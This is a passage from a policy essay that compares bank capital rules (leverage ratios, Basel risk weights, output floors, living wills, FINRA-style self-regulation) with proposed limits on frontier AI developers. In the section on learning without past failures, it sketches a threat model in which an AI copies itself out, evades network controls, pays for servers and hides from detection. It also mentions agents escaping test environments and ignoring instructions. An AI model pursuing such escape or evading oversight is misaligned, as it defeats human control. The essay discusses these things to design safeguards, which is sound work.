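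Other researchers found that the answer depends on the bank and the conditions. *Predicting bank failures* (Yang) covers 417 failures between 2008 and 2012. *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2012) examines how the risk of a crisis affects the comparison.

| Study | Banks | Better predictor of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Haldane and Madouros | About 100 of the world's largest | Leverage ratio |
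| Haldane and Madouros | About 8,500 American banks, mostly small | Risk-weighted ratio |
| Yang | Large banks | Leverage ratio |
| Yang | Smaller banks | Both ratios matter |
| Mariathasan and Merrouche | Banks under Basel II rules, when the risk of a crisis is low | Risk-weighted ratio |
| Mariathasan and Merrouche | Banks under Basel II rules, when the risk of a crisis is high | Leverage ratio |

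The results for small American banks might reflect the leverage ratio that the law already required them to meet, which may have pushed some of them into riskier assets that only the risk-weighted ratio would reveal. Haldane and Madouros also suggest that risk weights work better for simple banks, whose risks are easier to estimate.

A complex measure needs a lot of data to set its weights correctly. Haldane and Madouros fitted models of failure to random samples of the American banks and used the models to predict which other banks would fail. With a sample of 100 banks, a model with five indicators did worse than giving every bank the average failure rate. With 1,000 banks it beat the average, but a model with a single indicator of liquidity still did better than the five-indicator model.

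Frontier AI resembles the largest banks in a crisis more than a small bank in a quiet year, because its systems are complex, its risks are new, and there is very little data. This supports simple limits on AI, provided someone can find a simple measure that tracks the danger as reliably as leverage tracks it for large banks.

### How banks lowered their reported risk

The Basel II agreement of 2004 let banks use their own models to set risk weights. Regulators allowed banks that did so to hold less capital, to encourage better risk management. Banks could also lower their reported risk by choosing favourable assumptions. Mehta compares this to AI developers optimising their safety scores without becoming safer. Banks could repackage loans and switch to assets with low weights, so they could meet the requirements while remaining dangerously leveraged.

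Regulators responded with an output floor, which limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its risk-weighted assets. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of loans, which count as $80 billion of risk-weighted assets under the standard weights but $40 billion under its own model. If the bank needs capital equal to 8 percent of risk-weighted assets, using its own model cuts the requirement from $6.4 billion to $3.2 billion. The latest Basel rules set the floor at 72.5 percent of the standard figure, here $58 billion, so the bank needs at least $4.64 billion of capital.

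In this example, the floor halves the bank's gain from the optimistic model, but the gain is still $1.76 billion. American law has gone further by setting a floor of 100 percent, according to Haldane and Madouros.

Banks can game a leverage ratio too. Since it treats all assets equally, a bank at its limit can earn more by swapping safe assets for risky ones. In *The Leverage Ratio, Risk Taking and Bank Stability*, Grill, Lang and Smith studied a large sample of European banks and found that a leverage requirement led banks to take slightly more risk, but that the extra capital more than made up for it.

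A rule can also move risk to companies it doesn't cover. When American regulators required some banks to hold more liquid assets, some of the liquidity risk moved to exempt banks. A cap on frontier developers could similarly push dangerous work to smaller companies or other countries.

### Absorbing a loss

Bank capital absorbs losses after they occur. Three dollars of capital covers a two-dollar loss from bad mortgages, fraud or an earthquake, so the regulator doesn't have to predict the cause. Safety capacity mostly helps before something goes wrong, and safety research protects only against the kinds of failure it addresses. If a developer's safeguards fail in a way nobody thought of, its safety knowledge can't cover the damage the way capital covers a bank's losses.

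This difference invalidates any claim that a developer with enough safety capacity could survive a catastrophe the way a well-capitalised bank survives a bad year. For smaller accidents, a regulator could partly correct for it by giving extra credit for isolated networks, backups and the ability to shut a system down quickly, because these can limit the harm from many causes.

Requiring developers to hold actual money would achieve less. A developer that set aside 20 percent of $50 billion in annual revenue would have $10 billion, which is 8 percent of the damage from Hurricane Katrina.

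Bank regulators can tolerate some failures because the losses are limited and governments can compensate depositors. Haldane and Madouros point out that a banking crisis may cost as much as a war in lost output, but the economy eventually recovers. They estimate that the largest banks would have needed a leverage ratio above 7 percent to guard against failure in 2008, and that a threshold of about 4 percent would have best balanced missed failures against false alarms about sound banks.

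An AI regulator shouldn't balance the two kinds of mistake this way, or set a limit by trial and error, if one of them could be irreversible. It can instead choose the equivalent of 7 percent or more, though this would restrict some developers that would have been safe. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, likewise argues that harms nobody can undo or pay for require rules in advance, such as testing before release.

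When a sound bank runs short of cash, the central bank can lend to it. If a bank is beyond saving, regulators can wind it down while protecting its depositors. Mehta points out that nobody could do anything comparable once a misaligned system had spread.

But regulators also require large banks to write "living wills", which explain how to close them safely. Mehta would require similar plans for retiring or shutting down dangerous AI systems. For example, a hospital that relies on a system might need a tested replacement before the developer could turn it off. Planning early could also reveal dependencies that nobody had noticed. Such plans can therefore close the gap, but only while people still control the system.

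### Measuring both sides of the ratio

A bank's capital and assets are both measured in money, so a leverage ratio of 3 percent means that a 3 percent fall in the value of the assets would eliminate the capital. Capability and safety capacity have no common unit, so no particular ratio between them marks the point of failure.

The ranking of developers by their ratio of capability to safety can depend on where the capability scale starts. Suppose developer A scores 150 for capability and 50 for safety, while developer B scores 160 and 54. A has 3 points of capability for each point of safety and B has 2.96, so B looks slightly safer. If the people who run the capability index subtract 100 from every capability score, A has 1 point of capability for each point of safety and B has 1.11, so A looks safer even though neither developer has changed.

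This problem rules out a single ratio between two arbitrary scores, but a regulator can instead require particular safeguards and test results at each level of capability, as in the companies' conditional commitments. These requirements do not depend on the numbers used to label the levels.

Auditors can also check a bank's accounts, for example by asking borrowers to confirm their loans. At an AI developer, they can count the chips used for safety research but can't measure how much safety knowledge that research produces. Mehta notes that there is no balance sheet for capability either.

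Banks' financial accounts are not completely reliable either. Haldane and Madouros cite a survey in which more than half of investors didn't understand or trust banks' risk weights. In 2009, the British regulator asked banks to calculate how much capital they would hold against the same hypothetical portfolio. This made differences between their models easy to see.

An AI regulator could borrow this idea by planting flaws in a system, asking several assessors to judge it, and giving less weight to those who missed the flaws. That would expose careless or biased assessors, but it wouldn't help with a danger that every assessor and the regulator had overlooked. The audit gap is repairable for a developer's inputs and for known flaws, but much less so for the overall risk.

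### Learning without past failures

Bank regulators can compare hundreds of banks that failed with thousands that didn't. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts only five to ten companies that build frontier systems in the United States, and none has caused a catastrophe on the scale these limits are meant to prevent.

A regulator can learn little about the risk from a year without a catastrophe, and observing more developers for longer helps only somewhat. If ten developers each had a 0.83 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each month, close to the proposed ceiling, there would still be a 5 percent chance of three years without one.

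Banking researchers face a milder form of this problem in years when few or no banks fail. *Forecasting Bank Leverage* explains that standard models for predicting failure can't be estimated from such years, so it forecasts each bank's leverage, which can be measured whether or not the bank fails. An AI regulator could similarly track how often agents escape their test environments or ignore instructions. These minor incidents happen often enough to count, but nobody knows what chance of catastrophe a given number of them implies.

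A reverse stress test starts from a disaster and works backwards to what could cause it, while an ordinary stress test estimates what a given shock would do to a bank. The reverse test doesn't need past failures to work from. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) recommends it for attacks on the financial system that involve AI agents, because the most dangerous scenario may never have happened.

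For a frontier developer, the test might start by assuming that an AI has been running secretly on outside servers for a month. It would have had to copy itself, get past the network controls, pay for the servers and avoid detection. The regulator could then have people attack the defences against each step. This would reveal weak points but wouldn't show whether the monthly risk was 0.1 or 1 percent. The lack of past failures therefore makes a precise ceiling on catastrophic risk nearly unworkable, but it is a less serious problem for a crude limit with a wide safety margin.

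Investors also reassess banks every day. Haldane and Madouros find that a simple ratio using the market value of a bank's shares explained failures about ten times as well as the most complex Basel measure. Mehta notes that no market reprices a developer's safety in this way. Share prices can reflect the chance that a developer loses customers or pays damages, but they leave out harm to everyone else. And if a catastrophe would close the markets, nobody can profit by betting on it beforehand.

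This gap is minor compared with the lack of past failures. Regulators use accounts and inspections to supervise many small banks that have no traded shares. An AI regulator could require developers to publish their incidents and test results, which would at least give outsiders some evidence to judge them by.

### Changing the rules fast enough

Credit booms build up over years, so bank regulators have time to debate them. Under Basel III, they can require extra capital during a boom and usually give banks up to a year's notice. If an AI regulator gave a year's notice halfway through Gan's 18-month takeoff, the requirement would take effect three months after the takeoff ended.

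The regulator can close this gap by making most decisions in advance, as with Mehta's danger thresholds. The law could also let some rules change quickly. Thomas explains that in the securities industry, minor changes can take effect as soon as they are published, and the government then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes often take a few months, which could still be too slow near the end of a fast takeoff. An absolute limit already in force would protect people while the regulator caught up.

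### Borrowing the function of bank rules

Mehta raises a broader objection to his own proposal. His measures of danger and safety are estimates that depend on other estimates, the technology may change too fast for supervisors to keep up, and the American agency he has in mind is currently reluctant to enforce anything. The system could therefore look rigorous without making anyone safer, and people might accept more risk because they trusted it.

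He replies that he borrows only the function of bank rules. A capital requirement makes a bank strengthen itself before it takes on more risk, and AI rules could do the same for developers without copying the 3 percent figure. His scores still need testing, which he would do through exercises such as a staged attempt by an insider to steal a model.

This is a good answer to people who say that AI developers are not banks, but only a partial answer to the worry about false assurance. An exercise can measure how quickly a company notices a theft and responds, but not whether a system with a certain robustness score is safe enough to release. Bank regulators also trusted numbers that turned out to mean little, even though they were in dollars and auditors had checked them.

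The problem is already visible in developers' proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's plan for federal regulation specifies its ban on conflicting state laws far more fully than its measurement methods, thresholds and assessors, although the rest of the plan depends on these.

Until someone has validated the scores, a regulator could use them only to tighten a developer's limits, not to let it exceed an absolute cap. Developers would then gain less by inflating their scores, and an overly generous score could do less damage. However, a developer with excellent safeguards would sometimes have to wait with everyone else.

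### Bank rules that carry over

The evidence from 2008 supports backing up a complex limit with a simple one. For AI, a regulator might ask assessors to estimate the risk and also cap the share of compute that developers use for capability research. If the assessors were too optimistic, the cap would still apply. Haldane and Madouros argue that when nobody knows the probabilities, simple quantity limits are less likely to fail than rules that depend on a correct model. They also warn that simple rules can accumulate exceptions, citing the 298-page consultation document for an American ban on risky trading by banks.

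Bank regulators have been moving toward simpler capital requirements. The OCC's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026), a proposal from American bank regulators, would substantially simplify the risk-based requirements for the largest banks.

**Stricter rules for larger institutions.** Very large banks must hold extra capital because their failure would hurt many others. Mehta proposes a similar category for AI developers, based on their capability, computing power and how many other companies rely on them. There are so few frontier developers that almost all might qualify. The category's main benefit would be to exempt small companies and academic projects, which could otherwise face costs that only large companies can afford.

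A bank should raise capital while investors are willing to provide it, because in a crisis it may be able to meet its capital requirement only by selling assets. Doing safety research early has a similar advantage, as we saw in Gan's scenario.

But a buffer that costs nothing in good times may not restrain anyone. Perotti and Suarez give the example of a rule that makes banks hold safe assets against their short-term borrowing. Suppose the rule requires 30 percent. A bank that wants to lend 70 can borrow 100 short-term and put the other 30 into safe assets. If the safe assets earn as much as the borrowing costs, as they roughly did before the crisis, the bank loses nothing by complying.

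A safety requirement would place little burden on a developer whose safeguards far exceed what its current systems need. A regulator could avoid this by basing the requirement on the systems the developer plans to build next.

### Supervised self-regulation

AI supervisors, like bank supervisors, need to be independent of the companies they supervise. They also need technical experts, whom the companies can usually pay much more. Some people therefore want to copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an institution from the securities industry.

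FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Every firm must belong to it, and fees from the industry pay for its $1.3 billion budget. It can fine members or expel them from the business, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it and must approve its rules.

The Trump administration took up the idea of an AI regulator like FINRA in July 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for one that would report to the SEC, according to Eastland and Cook in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*. Demis Hassabis had published a similar proposal that week. Google had proposed its own version in June, according to Thomas (2026) in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*.

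Thomas argues that this regulatory model suits AI because all developers would face the same rules, so being careful would not put any of them at a disadvantage. The regulatory body could also pay engineers about $1 million a year, which a government agency normally can't do.

The danger is that the industry would write weak rules for itself. Thomas would give independent members a majority on the rule-writing body's board, as FINRA does with 12 public members and 10 from industry. The government supervisor could enforce the body's rules directly, and could impose its own rule if the body failed to write an adequate one by a deadline. Thomas would fund the body with a charge on companies that provide computing power, so that it didn't depend on a few large developers.

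Independence from the government matters as well. Thomas points out that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so he relies on the board, whose members only the board could remove. Mehta worries that a regulator with detailed knowledge of every developer could be used for surveillance or political revenge. He would limit by law how the regulator uses that knowledge and require Congress to renew its powers periodically.

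FINRA's record gives some reason for caution, because Bernie Madoff ran his fraud in the industry it oversees. Thomas thinks an AI body could watch its members more closely, because it might have only a dozen. But each member would also have far more influence over it than a typical brokerage firm has over FINRA. Bessent himself told Congress in September that the large AI companies must not capture their regulator, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

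*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) concludes that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Under a quantity limit, an industry body could design tests, inspect developers and update technical rules, while a public agency would set the cap. Thomas wants the supervisor to decide which developers must join, because existing members would have an interest in making that decision to their own advantage. They would have an even stronger interest in the size of the cap, and Basel II shows the risk of letting companies help calculate their own limits.
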